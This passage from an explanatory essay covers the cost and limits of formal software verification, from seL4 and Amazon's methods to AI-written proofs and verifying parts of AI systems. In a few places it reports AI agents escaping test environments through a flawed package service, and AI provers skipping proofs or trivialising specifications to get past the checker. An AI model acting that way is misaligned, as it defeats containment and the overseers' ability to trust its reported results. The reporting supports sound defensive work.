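Proof took much more work than ordinary software development, though how much more depends on what one counts. A standard formula gives 4 person-years for an unverified kernel of this size, and an earlier research kernel called Pistachio took about 6. The 22.7 person-years are nearly six times the formula's estimate and nearly four times the effort for Pistachio. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later settled on a factor of about five in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. In a 2016 blog post, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, one of the developers, microkerneldude, gives a factor of only two to three over Pistachio, which roughly fits the figures if the reusable tools are left out. The team thought a similar kernel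 would take 8 person-years the second time, only twice the formula's estimate, but that was a forecast by the people with the most experience in the world.

For this money, the team found 160 faults in the C code. They found 16 through testing and student projects before the proof began in earnest, and another 144 during the proof. That is about 19 faults per thousand lines, which is ordinary for new code. Most were simple. For instance, the interrupt controller returns a specific value when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of the kernel checked for a different value. Many of these simple mistakes could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

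### What the proof covers and what it assumes

If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, read past the end of a list as CrowdStrike's program did, or run code that an attacker has smuggled in as data. Later proofs show that a program running on seL4 can't change or read another program's data without permission. These later proofs were much cheaper. Klein told Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the proof about changing data cost a twentieth as much as the original one. The team could work from the short abstract specification and ignore the C code, because they had already proved that the code does nothing the specification doesn't allow.

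The proof that the machine code matches the C code also removed the need to assume that the compiler works correctly. The main remaining assumptions are that the hardware behaves as its manual describes, and that the code that starts the computer and a small amount of hand-written machine-level code are correct. The proofs do not rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns a secret by measuring how long another takes.

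The proofs also don't cover every version of seL4. In March 2026 Heiser wrote that the verification applied only to a single processor core, though nearly all modern computers have several. The version for systems that mix urgent and less urgent tasks was still unverified, with completion expected in 2027. A buyer therefore has to ask which version and processor the proof covers.

Tests also rest on assumptions, even though they run the real program. Klein and colleagues point out that testers assume their inputs represent real use, and that they often run the tests on different equipment from the customer's. A kernel that writes wrong data into the tables that control memory could pass even the coverage test for Level A aviation software, because the fault depends on the data rather than on which lines run.

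### Keeping the proof up to date

A change to verified code can invalidate its proof. The seL4 team automatically reruns all its proofs after each change, much as other teams rerun their tests. The checker shows which parts no longer hold, and someone then has to repair them.

Klein and colleagues could not give a general figure for this work, but they reported examples. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A special fast route for messages between programs took five months to verify, and the proof exposed a few faults in rare cases. A redesign of the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, took nine months of work. It took that long because it changed code throughout the kernel and introduced a new invariant, that every program in the queue is ready to run. The team had to show that nothing else in the kernel could make this false.

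The effort that verification takes affects what the developers are willing to change. In 2014 the kernel's verified route for passing messages took 227 processor cycles, while the best unverified version took 188. The kernel's longest delay in responding to an interrupt was about ten times what seemed achievable, because a faster design would have needed invariants that were hard to prove. *In Lockstep*, a blog post from CSIRO, the Australian research agency that later employed the team, describes how a deadline left a proof engineer no time to verify part of the debugging code, so the kernel's developers hid that code from the verified version.

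The proofs have nevertheless stayed current for 17 years, and they now run to well over a million lines.

### Why large systems cost so much more

Klein and colleagues studied their own records to learn how to predict the effort verification takes. They found that the size of a specification rises in proportion to the size of the code, and that effort rises in proportion to the length of the proof. But the length of a proof rose roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proves, measured by the number of distinct definitions in it. Together, these results suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

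Invariants plausibly explain this. A system with ten operations and ten invariants needs 100 small proofs, each showing that one operation preserves one invariant. With 100 of each, it needs 10,000. In seL4, invariants took up 80% of the effort in the larger of the two main proofs.

Suppose, then, that a specification of size n takes effort cn², where c is some constant. A specification ten times as large takes

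c(10n)² = 100cn²,

or a hundred times the effort. If the engineers can divide the system into ten equal modules and verify each one separately, the effort falls to

10 × cn² = 10cn².

seL4's own proofs took 11 person-years. Based on that figure, a kernel ten times the size would take about 110 person-years to verify as modules the size of seL4, instead of 1,100 as a single block. Ten million lines of code, the scale of a mainstream operating system, would take about 13,000 person-years as modules and about 15 million as a single block, if the rule that effort grows with the square of code size held that far.

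There are reasons to doubt that it does. The pattern was usually much weaker unless the researchers ignored definitions that appeared in a statement but played no part in its proof. A wider study of about 200 collections of proofs found a good fit in only about 50, though proofs about software were well represented among those 50. The three results also come from slightly different measurements. The square is better treated as a warning about growth than as a formula for quoting prices.

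Dividing a real system into modules also helps less than the calculation suggests. Each module's specification must describe how its neighbours behave, so the ten specifications are longer in total than the original. If this makes each one 30% larger, the effort rises from 10 to 10 × 1.3², or about 17. Modules that share data are harder to verify, because the proof for one must show that it never breaks what another relies on. seL4's functions depend on each other so heavily that the team could hardly divide it into modules. In an ordinary program, nothing enforces the boundaries between modules, so a fault in one can overwrite another's memory.

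A verified kernel can reduce how much other code engineers have to verify. Klein gave Muehlhauser the example of a log that no other program may alter. Proving this directly would mean examining every program that can write files, or verifying a whole file system. Instead, an engineer can place a small filter in front of the file system that refuses any request to write to the log. The engineer then has to verify only the filter, as long as the kernel guarantees that no program can bypass it.

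Formal verification works best when engineers design the code with it in mind. Klein thought that verifying code that wasn't designed for it would cost much more and might come too late to fix a serious problem. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, follows this approach, and most of its components have fewer than 500 lines. Its driver for one network device has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. Heiser reports that, based on early attempts, verifying such components with automatic tools looks feasible.

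### Does verified software fail less often?

The best comparison comes from compilers. CompCert is a C compiler whose main stages come with a proof that the instructions they produce do what the original program does. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published tests of CompCert and ten other compilers on randomly generated programs. They compiled each program in several ways and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one was wrong.

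"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 faults, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two most widely used free compilers. Every compiler tested at some point produced wrong instructions without any warning. In CompCert, which is partly formally verified, such faults appeared only in the parts without a proof, and after the developers repaired these, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more. CompCert is smaller than GCC and attempts fewer optimisations, which explains some of the difference. But the tests found optimisation faults in all the other compilers and none in CompCert's verified stages, where the proof should have made a difference.

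Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington spent eight months looking for faults that proofs had missed in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems keep shared data consistent across several networked computers. The researchers found 16 faults, some of which could crash a server or return wrong data.

| Where the fault lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and other software | 11 |
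| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

None of the 16 bugs was in the verified logic for coordinating the computers, which is notoriously hard to get right. The developers had made false assumptions about the outside world, such as how the operating system handles files. Most of the bugs were where the verified code meets other software, so Fonseca's team built a tool to test those interfaces, and it could detect 13 of the 16. This is a good reason to test verified software, especially at its interfaces. The three systems were research prototypes, however, so a commercial product might have better interface code.

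A military experiment tested the approach against attackers. In 2013 professional hackers working for DARPA broke into a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt its mission computer on seL4. They put the camera software in a sealed compartment, without making the software itself more secure, and rewrote the most critical parts of the system in a safer programming language. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the second attack, in February 2017, with a safety pilot aboard. The hackers had the source code and full control of the camera's compartment, but they could not affect the flight.

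Only a small part of the helicopter's software was formally verified, and the argument that the whole system was secure remained informal. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the proof from the effect of the new design, because nobody tested the same compartments on an unverified microkernel. It does show that engineers who are not experts in verification can add a verified component to an existing system and benefit from it.

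### The gap between the specification and the world

Three of the 16 faults Fonseca found were in specifications, and no proof about the code could have caught them. The requirements for Boeing's MCAS were also mistaken, with fatal results, and a proof that its code met them could still have succeeded.

Engineers can narrow this gap by proving things about the specification itself. The seL4 team proved that their specification keeps programs from reading each other's data. That property is much shorter and easier to judge than the full description of the kernel, but somebody must still decide which properties matter. Byron Cook, who leads verification work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), made this point in *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He imagined a perfect tool that could answer any question about a program, and said that even after 5,000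 satisfactory answers, the next one might reveal something the owner dislikes.

Klein distinguished the chance that a system is correct from the chance that outside events disrupt it anyway. He noted that a perfectly verified computer will still fail if someone drops it into a volcano. If a machine's hardware fails once in 100,000 hours, no proof about its software will make it more reliable than that. For the same reason, he saw little point in verifying a system whose surroundings are so unpredictable that even the best possible program would be right only half the time. Proof is most useful when people can state precisely what they want and how the system's surroundings behave.

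### Partial methods at Amazon

Few companies can afford a proof like seL4's, and most don't need one. AWS, the largest cloud company, proves only selected properties of selected components. A typical property might be that a program never writes a password to its logs, or that a customer's data never leaves a certain region. Cook prefers to leave the rest unspecified, so programmers can change how the code works without breaking the proof.

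In 2015 Chris Newcombe and colleagues described how AWS engineers wrote short mathematical models of their system designs in a language called TLA+ and ran a model checker on them. The checker found a fault in the design of the database DynamoDB that could lose data, but only after a sequence of 35 steps. Reviews and tests had missed it. Engineers needed only two or three weeks to learn the language well enough to get useful results. The method does not detect mistakes that programmers make when they turn the design into code.

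**Automatic proofs** work well for the rules that customers write to control who can use their data, which can interact in confusing ways. A solver can search for any request from outside a company that the company's rules would allow. It either finds one, which shows the customer an example of the mistake, or proves that no such request exists. AWS sells this as a service that customers can use without knowing any logic. AWS has since proved that the program that applies the rules, more than a billion times a second, interprets them as the solver does. Cook says that the proof for part of AWS's encryption software is also completely automatic, because such code has simple loops.

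**Comparison with a simple version** replaces proof with testing. In 2021 James Bornholt and colleagues described how AWS checks a new storage program of more than 40,000 lines. Engineers wrote a much simpler program with the same intended behaviour to serve as the specification. A tool runs both programs on huge numbers of random operations and reports any difference. This method had stopped 16 faults from reaching customers. Like any test, it can miss rare faults, but ordinary programmers can keep the simple version up to date themselves.

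AWS reserves proof assistants for its most critical code. It has used Isabelle to prove properties of a new component that isolates customers' virtual machines from one another. Cook guessed that this took about one verification expert for each engineer and about one line of proof for each line of code, far below seL4's 23, though he admitted that he hadn't looked closely. AWS has not published the total cost of its verification or the number of failures it has prevented, so the main evidence that the work is worthwhile is the company's willingness to continue it.

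A system's unverified parts can still bring down the verified ones. In October 2025 an outage disrupted much of AWS's largest region for most of a day, along with many websites and apps. Amazon traced it to two automatic programs that updated the network address of its DynamoDB database at the same time. One deleted the address, so other computers could no longer find the database.

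## Has AI made formal verification affordable at scale?

AI models can now write many of the proofs that used to take experts much of their time. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expects this to bring formal verification into ordinary software development (*Prediction*, 2025).

His argument is economic. For most systems, a proof costs more than the faults it would prevent. It is worth buying only if

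cost of the proof < reduction in the probability of a loss × size of the loss.

If a fault has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million loss, a proof that rules it out is worth at most $1 million. It isn't worth buying at $4 million, but it becomes a good investment if AI cuts the price to $400,000. However, Kleppmann also notes that users, rather than developers, bear the cost of faults. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, the proof is worth at most $100,000 to the developer, who would lose money even by paying $400,000.

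Kleppmann considers proofs one of the best uses for language models because a checker rejects every invalid proof. Most work that people give to agents has no checker this good. A model that succeeds on one attempt in 20 needs 20 attempts on average if the attempts are independent, and the failures waste only time and money. If the statement to be proved is false, though, no number of attempts will succeed.

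### Benchmarks

*Vericoding* means giving a model a formal specification and asking for a program and a proof that the program meets it. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on thousands of such tasks. The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one model |
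|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 68% | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,166 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 18% | 27% |

Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model must write more of it. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models' training in Lean was mostly mathematics. The tasks were small, typically solvable in under 100 lines. In a sample of the successes that the researchers inspected, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated ones.

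They also report that success at proving existing Dafny programs correct rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year. The comparison overstates the progress, because the first figure is for one model and the second counts every program that any of several models proved correct. The best single model reached 89%.

Later tests are harder. *Vero* (2026) requires agents to write and verify whole multi-module projects in Lean. The best agent completed 27 of 43 projects. It met more than 80% of the individual specifications, but often failed to find the invariants that different parts of a project shared. Invariants also took the most effort in the seL4 proof.

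Models have also become much better at reproducing proofs that people have already written. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 318 theorems in the reglang library, where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a model small enough to run locally proved 341 of 660 important theorems from seL4, with up to 256 attempts at each. In both cases the human proofs were already public, so the models may have seen them in training.

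### Real projects

Move is a programming language for contracts on blockchains. Its *borrow checker* rejects programs that might use a reference to data that no longer exists. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ilya Sergey, a co-author, worked with Claude to prove that a new set of rules for this checker is sound. This took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean.

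The developers of Lean cite an estimate of five to six months without AI, while the paper says such work would traditionally take a person-year. These estimates imply that AI cut the work by a factor of about four to eight, but nobody did the work without AI to check them. The proof covers the checker's rules, not the code that runs on the blockchain.

In *Mechanising a Regex-Based Borrow Checker* (2026), Sergey reports that he rarely wrote any of the proof himself. The AI model was best at routine cases and at repairing proofs after a change, but it sometimes kept trying to prove something false until he intervened. He estimates that this kind of guidance took about 30% of the effort. Failed proofs exposed three mistakes in the checker's rules, one of which would have made it reject valid programs.

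*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a compiler. The proof took about 96 hours with AI, while people had spent several months on a comparable one. However, the AI reused a method that those people had to invent, and nobody recorded how many hours the human supervisors spent.

Microsoft has verified some of the code it already uses. It is gradually rewriting SymCrypt, Windows' main cryptographic library, in Rust. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified 16,700 lines of Rust, some of it deployed and some experimental. At first, one layer of one algorithm took them about six months. An agent now verifies a whole additional algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review. The researchers decline to calculate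 a speed-up from these figures because their other tools improved at the same time.

The most ambitious result concerns xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) took 102 days to verify its 6,657-line kernel, which had not been designed for verification, and found 11 faults in it. Their main theorem implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem holds with eight processor cores running at once, which seL4's proof does not yet cover, and after a power failure at any moment.

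The theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a computer that never responded would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running the system is enough to show that it does respond. Unlike the seL4 team, they have not proved that one program can't learn another's secrets.

The proof has 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of the kernel, ten times seL4's ratio. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the virtual machines cost extra. The two researchers designed the overall method themselves and wrote 6,058 prompts, about 60 a day. If both worked full time, the project took about 0.56 person-years, or about a fifteenth of the effort per line of code that went into seL4's proofs.

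In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports that he worked alone with consumer AI subscriptions and, in five weeks, produced a verified chain from application code down to the design of a processor. No human reviewed any of the proofs. Because Hickey is describing his own project, his report deserves less weight than the work at Microsoft and MIT.

### Why mathematics may not predict software

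In September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, along with a version in Lean that took 17 hours to produce. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, John D. Cook, the blogger who defended cheaper, less reliable software, estimates how long the Lean version would have taken people. He starts from a 2005 estimate that formalising a page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours, and supposes that a research page takes 20 times as long. That gives 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours, nearly 8,000 times the 17 hours it took OpenAI.

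This compares human labour with the time that passed while computers worked. A reader of Cook's blog put the computing cost at $1 million to $2 million, without giving a source. If mathematicians cost $100 an hour, 132,800 hours would cost about $13 million, so using computers would be roughly seven to thirteen times cheaper. That is close to the savings in the software projects, but the hourly rate and the computing cost are both guesses.

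Software also has difficulties that mathematics mostly lacks. Programs keep changing, unlike theorems. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that competition problems, on which AI has been perhaps 100 times faster than people, are clean and well defined, whereas real verification involves messy code and ambiguous specifications. The proof tools can also be a bottleneck. In Lean's standard framework, the time to check a simple kind of program grew faster than the program's length, and Lean's developers had to build a new framework to fix this.

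### What a 100,000-line component would cost

The proofs for seL4's 8,500 lines of code took 11 person-years. A component of 100,000 lines is about 12 times as long, so without AI its proofs would take about 130 person-years if it divided neatly into modules of seL4's size, or about 1,500 if it didn't divide at all and effort grew with the square of its length. The middle column below assumes that the modules depend on each other enough to make each specification 30% longer. The fourfold saving is the lower estimate from the Move project, and the fifteenfold saving comes from xv6.

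| Person-years of proof | Neat modules | Imperfect modules | Single block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 130 | 220 | 1,500 |
| Fourfold saving | 32 | 55 | 380 |
| Fifteenfold saving | 9 | 15 | 100 |

If an expert costs $250,000 a year, verification with AI would cost between about $2 million and $95 million overall, and about $4 million to $14 million for a component that someone has divided up reasonably well. AI subscriptions at the xv6 rate would add only about $45,000, so even a tenfold error in that figure would hardly matter.

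The estimate depends most on how well the component divides, which changes it twelvefold. The saving from AI changes it by a factor of about four. Proving only selected properties, as Amazon does, would cost less than any of these figures. But the estimate leaves out the cost of working out what the component should do, and it relies on results from some of the world's most skilled verification teams, so an ordinary company would probably pay more.

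By Kleppmann's test, such a proof could easily be worthwhile for the most important software. The CrowdStrike outage caused a $5.4 billion loss, and a $14 million proof would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another such loss by just 0.26 percentage points. But a simple check would have prevented that outage, so a proof is most valuable against faults that far cheaper precautions like this would miss.

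One informal estimate puts the cost of using AI to find and fix most security holes in important open-source software at $1 billion to $2 billion, mostly for the AI itself. Its 90% range runs from $31 million to $168 billion, so it gives little more than a sense of scale. It also excludes the cost of formal proofs, which can show that no hole of a certain kind remains, whereas a patch removes only one known hole.

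$1.9 billion would pay for proofs of roughly 140 to 500 components of 100,000 lines each, at $4 million to $14 million per component. The proofs would require about 7,600 person-years of expert work. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. If there are 300, they would need about 25 years, so a shortage of experts could limit verification even if somebody provided the money.

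### Deciding what to prove

Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications. Specifications are unusually easy to write for cryptography, because public standards already describe each algorithm in detail. Ho and colleagues translated these standards into Lean almost line by line, ran the official test cases on the Lean versions, and proved some general properties, such as that decryption reverses encryption.

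Most software has no such standard. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) turned 500 real requests for changes to software projects into tasks with formal specifications. The requests were vague, so the researchers' tool worked from a correct solution to each one, which a programmer starting on a new request doesn't have.

AI can draft specifications, but a specification can look right and still allow wrong answers. Ten AI agents produced lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. That theorem alone does not rule out a "compressor" that returns every file unchanged.

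In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, Sergey (2026) recommends testing specifications before attempting any proofs. The tester takes an input with a known correct output and checks that the specification accepts that output, then generates other outputs at random and checks that the specification rejects them. For example, a specification for sorting might require only that the result be in order and contain everything in the input. Given an empty list, it would accept a list containing only 0, because it doesn't forbid extra numbers.

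Tests of this kind found that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks were too weak. The tests require few resources, but somebody has to supply the right answers, and they work best when each input has only one right answer. They work less well for conditions such as "there is some number for which this holds", because even many failed examples don't prove that no such number exists.

A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other. The Move theorem depended on 23 assumptions, mostly written by AI, so the researchers showed that all 23 held for 31 actual test programs. They also ran their version of the checker on 156 programs from the Move compiler's own tests to confirm that it accepted and rejected the right ones.

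### Models, maintenance and adoption

A proof about a program needs a mathematical description of the programming language and often of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from an official model of the RISC-V processor, but they found a fault in it and had to write their own models of the memory and the disk. Old languages are much harder to describe. COBOL, which banks and governments still use, has many incompatible versions, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions a formal description from the 1990s that covered only about 40% of the language. AI might translate such programs into a newer language, but somebody would still have to show that the translation behaves the same way as the original.

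**Proof maintenance** seems to be getting easier. Sergey and Claude extended the Move proof to cover a new type of data in one day, changing more than 30 files. Ho and colleagues use agents to repair proofs when SymCrypt's code changes, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their whole proof from Rocq to Lean. But all three projects are recent, while the seL4 team has kept its proofs current for 17 years. AI also tends to write longer proofs, which may matter if people ever need to understand one to repair it. The compiler proof was nearly 50% longer than its human counterpart.

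**Persuading maintainers** to adopt verified code may take longer than proving it correct. Developers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypted internet connections, yet most applications still use the unverified OpenSSL. The two have different interfaces, so switching means rewriting the application. Likewise, the many programs that use the original zlib won't benefit from lean-zip until their maintainers switch to it. Ho and colleagues report that engineers distrust generated code because they fear they won't be able to maintain it, so the team verifies SymCrypt's Rust code as Microsoft's programmers wrote it.

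### Faults in the proof tools

A checker that accepts false proofs would undermine the approach. Kleppmann describes the checker as a small program that is itself verified, but that was only partly true of Lean. *Lean4Lean* (2024) proved parts of a Lean checker correct and found a fault that could have let a false proof through, which the developers then fixed. Such faults are rare. According to the paper's published version, nobody ever reported one in the checker of the previous version of Lean, Lean 3.

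Other parts of the tools have faults too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had Claude test lean-zip over a weekend, with more than 105 million runs. The tests found no memory faults in the verified code, but they found one in the software that runs Lean programs, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. A 156-byte file could also crash the unverified part of lean-zip that opens archives. Every fault was outside the proofs, as with CompCert.

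AI provers create a further risk because they make so many attempts that they may find ways around the checker. Bursuc and colleagues saw models use commands that make the checker skip a proof, and had to guard against changes that made the specification trivially true. Their software blocked the tricks they knew about. A stronger defence, which Lean's developers encourage, is to run each proof through several independently written checkers. Knight and Leveson showed that separately written programs can share mistakes, but a false proof would have to pass every checker.

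### Forecasts and what has happened since

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gave three to ten times as the most plausible speed-up over the next few years, without a major effort to accelerate verification. The Move result falls within that range, and the xv6 result already exceeds it. The essay also expressed doubt about how much AI would help with programs that do several things at once, and cited the multi-core version of seL4 as an unverified example. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since verified a different multi-core kernel, but the doubt was partly justified because they worked out how to reason about such a system themselves and used AI mainly to carry out the details.

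Sergey warned in early 2026 that AI might do less well with unconventional proofs, including some in Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. The xv6 proof builds on Iris, so the range of proofs AI could handle had grown within months.

Kleppmann, the most optimistic forecaster, could imagine the whole process becoming automatic within a few years, with cultural resistance as the main remaining obstacle. In 2025 the verification company Galois had found, in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, that Claude could complete many complex steps alone but needed an expert as its "project manager". In 2026 the experts at MIT were still sending about 60 prompts a day, though for a far larger proof.

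## Which parts of an AI system can be formally verified?

However easy it becomes to produce proofs, somebody still has to state precisely what to prove, and the system has to be simple enough for a proof to cover it. Both conditions are easiest to meet in the conventional software around a model and hardest in the model itself. The table lists the parts of an AI system from the outermost software inwards.

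| Part | Example of a property | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | No outsider can read this data | In commercial use at Amazon |
| Isolation | One program can't read another's memory | Proved for small kernels such as seL4 |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code does | Proved for most of CompCert, on ordinary processors |
| Serving code | The software picks the most probable word when told to | Projects have only recently begun |
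| Training code | The marker never sees the chain of thought | Research prototypes have proved other properties |
| Small network | Tiny changes to this image don't change its label | Proved for some networks with millions of learned numbers |
| Frontier model | It never helps a poisoner | Nobody can state this precisely |

### Access rules and isolation

Suppose a company wants to prove that agents in a test environment can't reach the internet. Its engineers can represent every machine and service as a point and every permission as an arrow. "Agents may use the package service" and "the package service may contact the internet" each look sensible, but together they give agents a route to the internet. A program can check every possible route by starting at the agents' machine and following arrows until it finds no new points. With 10,000 points there are at most 100 million arrows, which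 a computer can examine in seconds.

This proof assumes that each service does only what its permissions allow. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 by exploiting flaws in the package service, so containing them would also have required either a proof that the service handles every request correctly or a small verified filter in front of it. Anthropic's test environments, by contrast, were connected to the internet, and finding that out did not require a proof.

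A verified kernel can also isolate an agent's program from everything else on the same machine. But models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and control software that the kernel's proof doesn't cover. Information can also still leak through timing.

In June 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). RAND researchers also helped to write *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. Formal verification of security properties, such as a guarantee that a model can't copy itself out, ranked ninth in importance, while rules for what agents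 may do ranked third. Simpler measures, such as a library of security tools and plans for responding to incidents, ranked highest in a separate list ordered by cost-effectiveness.

The group was small, and some of the people who ran the exercise had a stake in it. Gekker and colleagues disclose that staff of Irregular, the firm that built Anthropic's misconfigured tests, helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-author runs a start-up that could profit from the recommendation on formal verification. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

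RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a possible data center, designed around such guarantees, that would run trained models while protecting them from the most capable states. The system is divided into strictly separate parts, some of them joined by data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Formally verified protocols control what crosses between the parts. Each component has as few features as possible, which makes it easier to verify. Because connectivity is limited and the software stays fixed, the design suits a model that answers questions for an intelligence agency better than one that books flights.

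### Compilers, serving code and training code

In 2025 a compiler fault at Anthropic sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. This step has a short specification: if the software is supposed to pick the most probable word and returns word i, then pᵢ ≥ pⱼ for every other word j. Proving this property for the compiled code would have ruled out the fault.

Most of the arithmetic is harder to specify, because rounding makes a total depend on the order of addition. Engineers therefore can't require a faster version of a program to give exactly the same result as the original, and have to prove that the difference is small. For a sum of n numbers, the standard worst-case error is about

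(n − 1) × u × (the sum of the numbers' sizes),

where u is the largest relative error from rounding once. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so adding 10,000 numbers gives an error of at most 0.06% of their combined size. In a 16-bit format that is common in AI, u is about 0.4%, and the same formula gives 3,900%, which guarantees nothing. The real error is usually much smaller because roundings in opposite directions partly cancel, but a worst-case proof can't count on that. (In practice, the hardware often does the additions in 32 bits for this reason.)

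GPUs add another difficulty because they run thousands of threads, or strands of a program, at once. If two threads each add 1 to a counter that holds 5, both may read 5 and write 6, when the answer should be 7. Alastair Donaldson of Imperial College London led work on GPUVerify, a tool designed to prove that a GPU program has no such *data races*. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, explains that his team chose to prove only this property, not that programs give the right answers, so that the tool could be highly automatic. It still depended on fragile solvers. Renaming a variable can cause a proof that succeeded the day before to fail, and engineers at Amazon have reported that this fragility delayed releases of their verified access-control program.

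Donaldson later spent a decade mostly on *fuzzing*, which tests programs with huge numbers of random inputs, because it found real bugs in programs with millions of lines. Formal verification seemed to take many researchers even for a short program. He became more optimistic about formal proof after using the AI models of late 2025. He now works on Keystone, a project by Imperial and the Swiss university EPFL to build formally verified software for serving language models. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, pays for it. Donaldson presents the project as a way to find out how much of the promise is real, and the evidence on serving code so far does not settle that question.

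Training code also has some properties that engineers can state exactly. Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally let the software that marks a model's work see its chain of thought. The opposite requirement is that for any answer a and any two chains of thought c and c′,

score(a, c) = score(a, c′).

Changing the reasoning without changing the answer must never change the mark. Engineers know how to prove properties of this kind, but it is easier to write the marker so that it never receives the chain of thought. Neither method stops training from affecting the reasoning indirectly, because rewarding an answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

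The calculations used in training can also be proved correct. In 2017 Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill built a small training system called Certigrad in Lean. To adjust a model's learned numbers, training estimates how a slight change in each one would affect the model's error. They proved that Certigrad's estimates are correct on average. The proof assumed exact arithmetic, so it did not cover rounding. More importantly, such a proof shows that the developer trained the model by the intended method, but not that the resulting model behaves well.

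### How to verify a network

A trained network is a long calculation, so in principle people can prove properties of it. The usual method is to take a range of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can produce. If the output range stays within the safe limits, the property holds for every input in the original range, including those nobody tested.

However, the ranges become too wide. Suppose that an input x lies between 0 and 1, that two units both compute x, and that the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. But simple bounds record only that each unit lies between 0 and 1, not that the two are equal, so they allow any difference from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct, since it contains 0, but it can't prove that the result stays below 0.5. Later layers start from this range and usually widen it further. If each layer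 doubled the width, 30 layers would multiply it by about a billion.

Better tools keep a formula for each unit instead of a pair of numbers. Here both formulas are x, so the tool gets exactly x − x = 0. But real networks also contain steps whose graphs are not straight lines. A common one replaces negative values with zero, so z becomes max(0, z). If z lies between −1 and 1, a tool can enclose this bent line between two straight ones, 0 below and (z + 1)/2 above. This again loses some precision, because at z = 0 the true value is 0 but the enclosure allows anything up to 0.5.

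The tool can recover it by treating z < 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, because the line is straight in each. But n such units can produce 2ⁿ cases, which is about a billion for 30 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Modern tools therefore use the enclosures wherever they are tight enough and split only the units whose enclosures add the most error.

In an early success in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental networks, each with 300 of these units, that advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft. The networks had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could state requirements directly. One requirement was not to recommend a strong turn when a weak one was enough.

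Since then the tools have grown much stronger. An annual competition for them has included an image classifier with about 138 million learned numbers, though only for very small changes to its input. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion, over a thousand times as many. The most common property to check is that a particular image keeps its label when no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Proving this helps against some attacks, but each proof covers only one image and doesn't show that the original label was right. Proving that a label is right would require a definition of, for example, a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody can write. Language is harder still, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

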